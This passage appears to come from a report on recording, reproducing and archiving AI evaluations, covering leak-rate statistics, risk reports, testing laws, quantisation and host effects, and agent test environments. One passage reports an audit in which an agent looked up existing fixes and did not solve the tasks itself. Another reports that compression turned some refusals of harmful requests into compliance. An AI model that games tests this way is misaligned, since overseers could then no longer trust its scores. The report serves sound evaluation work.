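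Suppose Nowak removes the old tickets and a new set of 1,000 trials produces no leaks. The upper bound is then still about 0.4%. To bring it to 0.1%, he would need about 3,700 trials without a leak.

The calculation also assumes that future questions resemble the tested ones. August's customers wanted refunds and delivery dates, and as far as anyone knows, none of them was trying to get someone else's details. A person who asks "Whose order is that in your example?" is sending a kind of question that the test did not include. If a share $a$ of the traffic is of an untested kind, with a leak rate of $q$, then the overall rate is

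$$(1-a)\,p + a\,q$$

Suppose $a$ is 2%. The company has no evidence about $q$, so it can't rule out a leak on every one of those questions, and the upper bound for all traffic rises from 0.9% to 2.9%. That 2% of questions could cause more than twice as many leaks as all the rest. More trials with August's questions would provide no evidence about $q$.

A percentage is even less useful against an attacker, who can find a wording that works and send it a hundred times. So the company needs a separate test in which people try to extract data. For the same reason, Marsh limited her approval to English and to a number of conversations small enough for staff to read. These limits keep the traffic closer to what Nowak tested, but they don't keep attackers out.

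### Safety cases and risk reports

An entry this short leaves out most of the reasoning. In industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, operators record their reasoning in a safety case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The writer starts with one main claim and divides it into smaller ones until each rests on something a reader can check. The help desk's main claim might be that the assistant will rarely reveal customers' data in ordinary support conversations. That would depend on smaller claims that few indexed pages still contain such data, that the assistant seldom repeats it, and that staff will notice when it does. If someone finds 200 more pages with names on them, the company can see which part of the argument has failed.

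Some AI developers now publish documents with a similar purpose. Anthropic says its first *Risk Report*, from February 2026, goes beyond the system cards it publishes with each model, and it expects to produce a new report every three to six months. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, each report has to cover threat models, evidence, safeguards, a risk analysis and a review of past decisions.

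These reports matter more now because the policy behind them has changed. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Zvi thinks the most important commitments in version 3 are the periodic reports, a roadmap of safety goals, and points at which senior people can veto a large advance in capability. Outsiders could check a model against the old rule, but now they have to follow someone's judgement.

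Anthropic published its second report on 14 August 2026. It is 186 pages long and also describes an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). The report claims that automated research and development, where AI models build better AI models, poses a low risk.

The claim begins with test results. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests of this ability have saturated, meaning models now score too close to the top for the tests to measure further improvement. A saturated test can set a lower bound on a model's capability, but not an upper bound. Anthropic kept the rating at "low", but with noticeably less conviction. The first missing link is therefore between the score and the rating, where Anthropic now has to use its own judgement for what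 the tests used to show.

The next link should connect the rating to a person. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* lists the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold Anthropic to its public mission, among those who can veto big advances. An outsider can therefore name at least one person in the chain, the chief executive, Dario Amodei. But a veto shows only who could have stopped something, not who looked at this "low" rating, with its weakened evidence, and accepted the risk. Marsh's line in the help desk's entry identifies that person for the help desk, and an equivalent line is the second missing link here.

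A risk assessment can also be wrong because a safeguard isn't running. In February, Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would help someone make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and in August it made that assessment less favourable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters had been off for those chats for eleven months. rud.is adds that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. The help desk's entry records that Nowak checked the safeguards on the live server because an approver who only sees "filter: on" in a document may be accepting a risk that nobody has reduced.

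### What the law requires

Current law requires very little of the information in the help desk's entry. Most duties to record tests fall on the companies that train the largest models, and several of those duties have not yet taken effect.

| Law | Who has to act | Test records | How long to keep them | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model developers | Documentation of testing and results | 10 years under the Code of Practice | In force |
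| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | System providers | Test logs; dated and signed test reports | 10 years | Not yet applicable |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Deployers | Automatic logs of use | At least 6 months | Not yet applicable |
| California SB 53 | Large model developers | Published summaries of risk assessments and results | 5 years for anything redacted | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Large model developers | Much the same as California | 5 years for anything redacted | From 1 January 2027 |
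| Illinois SB 315 | Large model developers | Similar summaries, plus a signed audit report | Audit report: deployment plus 5 years | Framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

The European duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers may follow the Code of Practice or show in another way that they comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). In the Code's transparency chapter, the European Commission (2025) asks developers to keep their model documentation up to date. A separate safety chapter covers the detailed evaluation records for the most capable models.

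The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) comes closest to a duty of replication. Under its Appendix 3, evaluations should be reproducible, and METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, lists reproducibility alongside internal and external validity in a template based on the Code. The chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, not to the systems that other companies build on them. Its drafters assumed this would cover about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Act requires developers to keep the documentation for regulators, who can request it, but gives customers and researchers no right to repeat the tests.

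A bill that New York legislators passed in 2025 would have gone further by requiring large developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to "replicate the testing procedure". Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists this duty, along with a requirement to keep the records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the earlier article and replaces it with one that has no such duty, so some summaries written at the time are now wrong. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* dates the final text's adoption to 27 March 2026.

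New York's remaining requirements are close to California's. Before or when it releases a new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The only retention rule in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* requires a developer that redacts part of a published document to keep the redacted text for five years. The section does not require developers to keep the model's replies, the sampler settings or the verdict on each item, so a developer could comply fully and still be unable to repeat its own test.

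The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds an outside check by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The lead auditor signs a report that covers, among other things, whether the developer has designated senior people to be responsible and given them real authority. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), neither California nor New York requires such an audit. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on its safety framework and published reports, but does not have to rerun any evaluation. The developer may forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes away.

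All three state laws apply to developers whose models took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train, but most of the duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts a handful of models above that training threshold today. In both New York and Illinois, "catastrophic risk" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from one incident, so a leak of three order numbers falls far below it.

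A company that only deploys a model therefore has few specific duties to record tests. New York City's rule on auditing hiring software is an exception, because it applies to the employers who use the tools. Once Europe's high-risk rules apply, providers of systems for uses such as recruitment will have to judge the residual risk acceptable, and deployers will have to keep the logs under their control. An ordinary help desk is not on the list of high-risk uses. But if the company has customers in Europe, data protection law already requires it to document every breach of personal data, even though no AI law requires it to keep the test that predicted the leaks.

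### Empty signatures and fear of lawsuits

Critics of sign-off argue that a company can fill in every field without anyone making a decision. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) examined the loss of a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed that a type with thirty years of service was safe anyway. They left about 40% of the hazards marked "open", and the safety case was still approved. A director with a launch date and forty entries to sign may also treat signing as a formality.

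Honest entries can also create legal risk for the company that writes them. Marsh signed a statement that her company expected to expose about six customers' data. One of those customers could use that statement in court, and a nervous lawyer might tell Nowak to stop calculating upper bounds and to discuss leaks only by phone. The state laws may also encourage vagueness. New York and Illinois can fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own safety framework up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Since the developer writes that framework, it has a reason to promise little in it.

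Supporters of the record can reply that leaving the entry out would not change what the company knew. Nowak's 1,000 replies would still exist, and Iqbal would still remember her objection. The company would probably look worse in court if it had found the leak and kept no account of its safeguards or its reasons for going ahead.

Legislators have also made it somewhat safer for developers to be candid. New York and Illinois both exempt a mistaken statement about catastrophic risk if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time, and both shield incident reports from freedom-of-information requests. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that neither law lets private individuals sue over violations. These protections cover frontier developers, so they would not help Marsh.

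Staff who disagree also need protection, or they will leave the dissent field empty. Illinois will require large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who raised a concern monthly, and report to directors quarterly. California's law lets covered employees sue over retaliation. Davis Wright Tremaine finds no whistleblower provisions in New York's law. Anthropic already has an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its scaling policy, according to its *Voluntary commitments*.

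The August report is some evidence that a developer will admit mistakes in public. Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap and revised its verdict, and got an embarrassing headline for it. But this is only one company, it chooses what to disclose, and outsiders can't count the mistakes it left out. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic's list of policy changes, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review of these reports and must approve the reviewers. Such a review lets someone other than the report's writers look for omitted mistakes.

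The complaint that approvers sign without reading is harder to answer, because no template can make them read. The fields that help most are those that can be checked against later events, such as the number of leaks at which the company will stop the assistant. If staff find six leaks in the second week, enough to cross that threshold, and the assistant is still running in the third, anyone with the ledger can see that the company ignored its own limit. The company can also review each approver's record. An approver who has signed forty entries without refusing any, adding a condition or letting one expire is probably not reading them.

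## Does changing the precision, sampler or host change behaviour?

Research on storing model weights at lower precision shows that average scores often barely move while individual answers and refusals change a lot. In the invented help desk example, Helen Marsh approved an assistant running on the company's own server with 8-bit weights and a temperature of 0.2. Suppose an engineer later wants to store the weights at 4 bits so that the model fits on a cheaper graphics processor. The research gives some support both to calling this maintenance, since nobody has retrained the model, and to treating the 4-bit copy as a new product and repeating every test.

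### What rounding does to a weight

Take four weights: 0.12, −0.50, 0.33 and 0.02. A simple 4-bit method represents each one as a whole number of steps between −7 and 7. The size of a step, called the scale, is the largest weight (ignoring its sign) divided by 7, so here $s = 0.5/7 \approx 0.0714$. Each weight then becomes

$$\hat w = s \cdot \mathrm{round}(w/s)$$

At 8 bits the method has 127 steps on each side of zero, so the errors are much smaller.

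| Original | In 4-bit steps | Rounded | Weight at 4 bits | Weight at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.68 | 2 | 0.143 | 0.118 |
| −0.50 | −7 | −7 | −0.500 | −0.500 |
| 0.33 | 4.62 | 5 | 0.357 | 0.331 |
| 0.02 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0.020 |

If all four inputs are 1, the original weights add up to −0.030. The 8-bit weights give −0.031 and the 4-bit weights give 0. In a real layer many of these errors cancel, but the remaining error can still reverse the ranking of two nearly tied tokens.

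The label "4-bit" does not identify the quantisation method. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) divide the range from the smallest weight to the largest into 15 equal steps. Their formula turns the same four weights into roughly 0.109, −0.50, 0.33 and −0.002.

The record also needs the group size, which is the number of neighbouring weights that share a scale. If a weight of 2.0 joined the four above, the scale would rise to 2/7, and both 0.12 and 0.02 would become zero. Smaller groups limit this error but take more memory, because each group has its own scale and offset. If the scale and offset take 16 bits each, a weight takes $b + 32/g$ bits for precision $b$ and group size $g$. At 4-bit precision, that is 4.25 bits with groups of 128 and 5 bits with groups of 32. In Khan and T's simulations on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, the 4-bit copy disagreed with the 8-bit copy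 on 50.6% of multiple-choice questions with groups of 128, and on 44.0% with groups of 32.

Most companies would use a better method than plain rounding. GPTQ corrects for rounding errors as it works through a layer. AWQ finds the most important weights and rescales them to reduce their rounding error. Both methods first run a sample of text, called calibration data, through the model. The choice between them can matter more than the number of bits. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to 3 bits in groups of 128 weights. Its score on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, fell from 85.6% to 71.6% with GPTQ and to 47.0% with AWQ.

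An engine may also round the activations (the numbers passed from layer to layer) and the attention cache, which stores intermediate results. Researchers write "W4A16" for 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and add "KV8" for an 8-bit cache. As an invented example, the precision field for the engineer's proposed copy might contain "AWQ, W4A16, groups of 128, 16-bit cache, calibrated on 512 customer questions, file hash attached".

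Low precision does not always mean that a model has been damaged. According to *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques*, Moonshot AI fine-tuned that model at 4 bits. The record should therefore include both the precision at which the developer released the model and the precision at which the deploying company serves it.

### Answers that change while the average stays level

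In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) proposed judging compressed language models by how many answers change, as well as by accuracy. They compared 16-bit models with six kinds of quantised copy on seven sets of questions. Accuracy changed by no more than 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers were "flips", meaning they went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Flips exclude changes from one wrong answer to another. Including those would have raised the total for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, by 43%.

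Gains and losses nearly cancel, even though a damaged model has more ways to get a question wrong than right, because a model is usually less confident in its wrong answers and a small disturbance changes more of them. 4-bit AWQ changed 6.0% of Llama2-13B's right answers on MMLU and 14.6% of its wrong ones. If the model had started with 550 right answers out of 1,000, it would have lost 33 of those and changed 66 of the other 450. If a third of the 66 became correct, it would have gained 22, and its score would have dropped by only 1.1 points even though 55 answers had switched between right and wrong. Dutta and colleagues found that usually more than a third of the changed wrong answers become correct, which brings gains and losses even closer.

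The same experiments show that bit count alone can be a very poor guide to how much a model's answers will change. SmoothQuant, an 8-bit method, changed 36.4% of the correct answers of Yi-34B, a larger chat model. Another 8-bit method changed 1.6%, and 4-bit AWQ changed 3.4%. Dutta and colleagues ran SmoothQuant on a different engine from the others, so the engine may explain part of the difference. A ledger that recorded both the method and the engine would let someone test this.

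Whether flips matter depends on the use. A company that only cares about its average score on similar questions can reasonably ignore them, as Dutta and colleagues partly concede. But they also found that copies with many flips gave noticeably worse replies on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation. MT-Bench has only 80 two-turn questions, and GPT-4 marked the replies, so the result is decent evidence that quality fell but a poor estimate of how much.

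Some flips would happen even without compression. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of a small decision-making model, counts these by rerunning the uncompressed model with other batch sizes and orders. The help desk can use its null runs for this. Suppose the engineer tests the 4-bit copy on the 1,000-item battery and it passes 896 items, against 900 at baseline. It fails 67 items that passed at baseline and passes 63 that failed, so 130 verdicts changed, whereas the null runs normally differ on about 60. The 90% interval for the change in score runs from −2.3 to +1.5 points, which is within the company's 3-point margin, so the 4-bit copy is equivalent if judged only by its average score.

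The company had also decided in advance to report refund questions separately, which revealed a loss that gains on unrelated questions had hidden. The 4-bit copy lost 15 refund items and gained 2, mostly because it declined to discuss refunds at all. A split that uneven would occur by chance about twice in a thousand tests.

A company with both copies on its own machine can estimate the disturbance before it grades anything. It feeds both copies the same text and compares their probabilities for each next token. If the original gives token $v$ the probability $p(v)$ and the compressed copy gives it $q(v)$, the total variation between them is

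$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v |p(v) - q(v)|$$

Suppose the original model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5%, and the copy gives them 46%, 48% and 6%. The total variation is 4%, and the most likely token has changed. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) measured 802 compressed or deliberately disturbed copies of 19 models. The share of positions where the most likely token changed was typically 1.05 times the average total variation, so an average of 4% means a change at roughly one position in 24. Compression reports more often give the KL divergence, another measure of distance between probabilities. Felicio found that comparing KL figures from different models and texts misidentified the gentler compressor in 11% of cases, against 1% for total variation. Neither measure shows whether the new tokens make the answers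 worse.

### Where compression is nearly harmless

Several careful studies support the case for fewer re-runs. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on mathematics, science and programming. Rounding both weights and activations to 8 bits preserved accuracy across tasks and model sizes. Rounding only the weights to 4 bits usually lowered accuracy by 1% or less, though the smallest model lost 1.36%. At 3 bits, the losses became serious. These results are for the best method at each precision, so a company that uses a library's default may lose more accuracy.

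Easy questions also make compression look safer than it is. Liu and colleagues found that compressed models lost up to four times as much accuracy on the hardest mathematics set as on the primary-school problems. A help desk that tests its 4-bit copy only on questions like "What are your opening hours?" will learn little about how it handles a disputed refund.

The small model that Lotfi and colleagues tested made 265 errors on 500 problems with 3-bit AWQ, up from 72. In 139 of the 265, it reached the right answer in its reasoning and then abandoned it, often after a word like "wait" or "alternatively". Its average reasoning length grew from 5,200 tokens to 23,400, so this compressed model would also cost more to run than its size suggests. Milder compression left accuracy and length close to the original. A 14-billion-parameter model lost 4.0% of its average accuracy even with 3-bit AWQ.

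Some large models tolerate rounding badly, although they are commonly believed to tolerate it better than small ones. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) reports average losses of 0.8% and 0.2% for two 8-bit formats. With nf4, a widely used 4-bit format, Llama-3.1 8B gained 0.6% and Llama-3.1 70B lost 32%. On ONERULER, a test with inputs of 64,000 tokens and more, Llama-3.1 70B lost 59% of its accuracy with nf4, while Qwen-2.5 72B gained 0.6%. A published result for one model is therefore weak evidence about another, even if the two are similar in size and use the same format.

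### Refusals can move in either direction

Accuracy is an unreliable guide to how compression affects safety. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy on medical exam questions better than any other model in the study. Yet at 4 bits it refused 30.7% of harmful medical requests, down from 37.3%. Refusal rates varied more between models than between precisions, ranging from 10.2% to 74.9% across the five uncompressed models.

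Averages across models can hide these changes. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) counts how often small models refuse 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones. Across all the models, the refusal rate was 18.6% at 16 bits, 19.6% at 8 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits. But at 4 bits, the rate rose by 22.4 percentage points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. At 8 bits, no model's change was statistically significant, and the largest was 3.6 points.

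Rounding a model's attention cache can change which requests it refuses, even when its overall refusal rate barely falls or rises. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested this with 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public safety test, leaving the model weights unchanged. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B's refusal rate fell only from 35.6% to 33.4%, but the model complied with 23 of the 114 requests it had previously refused and refused 16 others it had previously complied with. With a 3-bit cache, LLaMA-3.1-8B's refusal rate rose from 65.3% to 76.6%, but the model complied with about 25 requests it had previously refused.

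An 8-bit cache had a smaller effect, but it still turned between 0.9% and 10.0% of earlier refusals into compliance, depending on the model. Precision may not explain all of these changes. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites studies in which changing only the seed or temperature changed safety verdicts, and notes that audits of quantised models have produced conflicting results on whether refusals go up or down. A company should therefore repeat its refusal tests on the unchanged model before attributing changes to lower precision.

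### Sampler settings, reply limits and reasoning effort

Wrong sampler settings are a common cause of bad scores. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, users reported odd benchmark results, and the company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of them to misused settings. Moonshot's own service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode. The post does not give the number of points lost to each mistake.

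Sampler settings other than temperature and top-p can also change a model's output. Lotfi and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount from the raw scores of 50 words that express hesitation, such as "wait" and "perhaps". This shortened the models' reasoning by 12 to 23% on average and usually preserved accuracy. When they instead penalised 50 tokens on which the original and compressed models most agreed, many of them mathematical symbols, the reasoning grew by up to 41% and accuracy fell by up to 9.5%. A run record that lists temperature, top-p and seed but omits such penalties would not distinguish between these setups.

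When reply length is limited, a change in a model's style can change its score. Verma's experiment with eight-token replies is an extreme example. Liu and colleagues capped replies at 32,768 tokens. The 3-bit AWQ model in Lotfi and colleagues' study averaged 38,800 tokens on a set of programming problems, so that cap would have cut off many of its replies before they reached an answer. Moonshot's limits for its own tests range from 16,384 tokens for reading text in images to 98,304 for a mathematics competition. The run record should include the limit and the number of replies that hit it.

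According to the International Network, more reasoning effort generally improves results and costs more, with especially large effects in areas such as advanced mathematics, but its guidance gives no figures. Kaplan's drift experiments provide better evidence. In them, an altered model looked almost undamaged with reasoning on and far worse with it off. Testers should treat a change in reasoning effort as a change to the product.

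A ledger form that requires a temperature value does not work for models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.7, which do not apply a custom temperature. For Kimi K2, a correct host must reject any request that changes the temperature. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* describes a test that sends small requests with forbidden settings and checks that the host rejects every one. Only an explicit "bad request" error counts as a rejection, so a server timeout does not.

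The help desk could record each setting in two boxes, one for the value it sent and one for what the endpoint did with it: applied, ignored, rejected or not offered. If nobody knows, the help desk should record that. Contributors to the shared results database that Batzner and colleagues built leave out an unknown setting and mark it as absent, because a default value would look like a measurement.

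### The same weights on different hosts

A host can serve the right weights and still break a model's tool calling. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer ran Kimi K2 on vLLM, an open-source engine, and sent it the 4,000 requests in Moonshot's tool-calling test. The model on vLLM produced 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's own service.

The engineer found three causes, all of them in the software that turns a conversation into text for the model and back again:

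- The engine dropped an instruction to mark the start of the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the user's text instead of replying.
- It converted empty messages into a list structure, and the template printed that structure into the prompt as if someone had typed it.
- Its parser threw away tool calls whose identifiers did not match the expected format. Moonshot's service avoids this by renaming old identifiers before the model sees them.

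The final results table lists 1,007 valid calls out of 1,325 attempts after repairs to the template. The remaining errors included calls to tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's service blocks such calls by restricting which tokens the model can choose, and vLLM had no equivalent at the time.

The post also reports that 3,997 of the 4,000 requests completed successfully after the repairs. The figures for the broken version also add up to 3,997 completed requests, even though the assistant missed more than 80% of its tool calls. A monitor that tracked only completions would not have detected the problem.

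Moonshot built its public test because it saw such differences among many hosts. The test compares each host with Moonshot's own service on when the model calls a tool and whether the call is valid. Moonshot sells access to that service, so it benefits when other hosts look bad, and the test would give a lower score to a host that differed from the service by being better. But the engineer's repairs are public, so anyone can check them. Together with the failed endpoints in Gao and colleagues' audit and the 16.6-point spread between engines that Pape and colleagues found, they are a strong reason to record the host, the engine and the template.

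### Three faults at Anthropic

A provider that owns both the model and the servers can make similar mistakes. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that degraded Claude's replies in August and September 2025.

The first bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. It began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Around 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up requests tended to go back to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than the average. The share of requests affected also varied by cloud provider, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's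 and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

The second fault came from a wrong setting on one type of chip. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an English reply could contain a Thai word, or a program could contain an obvious syntax error. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight.

The third fault was in the sampler. Part of the system calculated probabilities in 16 bits and another part in 32, so the two could give different results for which token was most likely, and that token was sometimes dropped from the candidates. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024 and removed it in late August 2025, believing it had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a different bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Haiku 3.5 and suspects that it also affected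 some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The post doesn't report what share of requests the second or third fault affected.

Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and small trial deployments, but none of them caught the problem. Anthropic says this was because the evaluations were noisy and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so the final answer still passed. Each fault also had different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The third fault was especially hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

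A pass rate would have revealed little, judging by the help desk's figures. If 0.8% of requests go wrong and all of them fail, a 90% pass rate drops by 0.7 points. If 16% go wrong and those requests pass 10 points less often, it drops by 1.6. Both drops are smaller than 2.9 points, the smallest change that the company's 1,000-item battery can reliably detect. A simple text search would find Thai characters in an English reply much more easily, and Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters. It also decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

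The repair also changed the sampler. Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation and warned that a few users might need to adjust their top-p, because a slightly different set of tokens now falls inside the threshold. Runs recorded with "top-p 0.9" before and after the repair could therefore have used slightly different samplers.

### Which changes need a full re-run

The evidence justifies recording all of these fields, since doing so takes little effort and any of them can affect behaviour, but it does not justify a full re-run after every change. For the help desk, a short check could run 200 items from the battery, including every refund and personal-data item, and count truncated replies and malformed search queries.

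| What changed | Test | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weights or cache below 8 bits, or a new quantisation method at any precision | Full re-run, with refusals separate | Large differences between methods and models, and changed refusals behind level averages |
| Weights from 16 to 8 bits, by a method with good results on this model | Short check plus all refusal items | Average losses near zero and no significant rise in wrong refusals |
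| Host, engine or chat template | Short check, then full re-run if it passes | 218 valid tool calls instead of 1,286 |
| Reasoning effort, or a temperature, top-p or token penalty that the endpoint applies | Full re-run | Different length, accuracy and safety results from the same weights |
| Reply limit | Short check if no replies hit the old or new limit, otherwise full re-run | Compressed models that write several times as much |
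| A repair that the provider announces | Short check aimed at the fault, then full re-run if replies differ | Anthropic's warning about top-p |

A check of 200 items can detect a drop of about 6.4 points but will miss much smaller ones. It would easily have found the Kimi K2 fault, which left about 11 valid tool calls, compared with 64 from Moonshot's service. It would probably have missed Anthropic's first fault in early August, when fewer than two of the 200 requests would have gone to the wrong server.

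The sampler row has less evidence behind it than the others. It rests on Moonshot's account, the token-penalty experiment and the arithmetic of temperature, so a company with stable results at two temperatures could reasonably relax that row. At $15 a run, the help desk may as well run the full battery whenever someone is in doubt. But Moonshot's complete check takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, so a host that updates its engine every week has good reason to start with the five-minute test.

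## What must be archived when tools, environments and graders change?

A company can re-run its September test in December only if it still has everything the test used. The help desk in this example (the figures are invented) can keep its weights and its 1,000 questions, but the test also used a search index, a grader and the software that connects them, and all of these will change. The company has to keep a copy of anything that may disappear, because a version number or hash identifies a file but can't be used to rebuild it.

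The problem is worse for agents, which use tools over many steps to complete a task. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and runs it in a loop. Batzner and colleagues include results for CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% in a scaffold called Claude Code and 42.2% in one called CORE-Agent. The older Opus 4.1 did better in CORE-Agent, with 51.1% against 42.2%. Without the name of the scaffold, a reader could not tell which model did better.

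### From tool descriptions to the open internet

An agent reads the name and description of each tool before it decides which to call. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) cites experiments in which agents chose a tool more often after researchers made its description longer or more positive. A programmer who tidies a description may therefore change the score, even if the tool works as before.

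The agent works inside a container, a packaged copy of an operating system and its programs. Containers are hard to maintain. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when testing o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble. An agent that solved 70% of the 477 would score 70% if the tester dropped the missing problems and 66.8% if the tester counted them as failures.

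Saving the container may not be enough, because some agents install more software while they work. An agent that installs a statistics package in December gets the version available in December, or can't install it if the tester has blocked network access. The archive for such a task also needs local copies of the packages.

When an evaluation has a time limit, a slow server can lower an agent's score. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives examples in which small gains in efficiency made large differences to accuracy because time-outs had been cutting agents off.

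Network access can let an agent look up the answer instead of working it out. Cursor, which sells a programming assistant, audited runs on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, and found that Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the existing fix in 63% of the tasks it solved. After Cursor sealed the projects' version history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. If the 63% applies to Opus's first score, about 55 of its 87 points came from retrieved fixes. It lost only 14 points, so it could apparently solve most of those tasks unaided. Some of the loss may also have come from blocking legitimate documentation, so the drop may overstate the gain from cheating.

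### Six points from memory limits

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, did not match the official leaderboard. Each task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's servers guaranteed that amount but killed any container that exceeded it, even for a moment. The leaderboard's servers let containers exceed it briefly.

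Anthropic ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six settings, from strict resource limits to none. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of attempts under strict limits to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources. The score did not change significantly, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. With no limits, errors fell by another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4 points. The drop in errors can explain at most 1.6 points of that rise. Anthropic's explanation for the rest is that agents could now use memory-intensive approaches, such as installing large packages.

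The total gain from strict limits to none was 6 points. In a similar experiment on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, and Anthropic reports no significance test for this gain. Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction in several of its own models but has not rigorously tested other companies' models. These effects add to the variation between single runs that *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found, so a small leaderboard lead is weak evidence when the testers used different servers.

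Testers should record the resources guaranteed to a container separately from the limit at which the server kills it. They should also count crashes separately from wrong answers. If a run record has only "pass" and "fail", nobody can later tell whether a failure came from a weak agent or from a server with too few resources.

### The same recipe with different questions

The questions in an old test can also change without anyone editing them. Batzner and colleagues repeated public results from HELM, Stanford's evaluation framework, on their own machines. They ran three models of about 7 billion parameters (Pythia, Vicuna and Falcon) on 14 tests and compared the scores item by item. The original and repeated runs both used HELM, so the differences can't be explained by a change of framework.

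The Entity-Matching task is to decide whether two product listings describe the same thing. The official run and the repeat each had 1,000 items, numbered identically, but none of the items were the same. HELM builds a table of candidate pairs and draws from it with a fixed seed. A newer version of pandas, a common data-handling package, ordered the rows differently, so the same seed picked different pairs. The researchers noticed because they matched items by a hash of the full prompt and the reference answer. If they had matched by item number, they would have compared answers to different questions.

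On a reasoning test, Pythia's replies in the official run were empty and scored zero, while the repeat scored above zero. The official run had used a different host, where each reply began with a line break. HELM treated the line break as the signal to stop and discarded the rest of the reply. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the individual scores for each model matched between the two runs. Some disagreement is normal because the test samples at a temperature of 1.

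Different evaluation programs can also disagree because they use one name for two quantities. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and lower is better. For a total prediction error $\mathcal{L}$, the formula is

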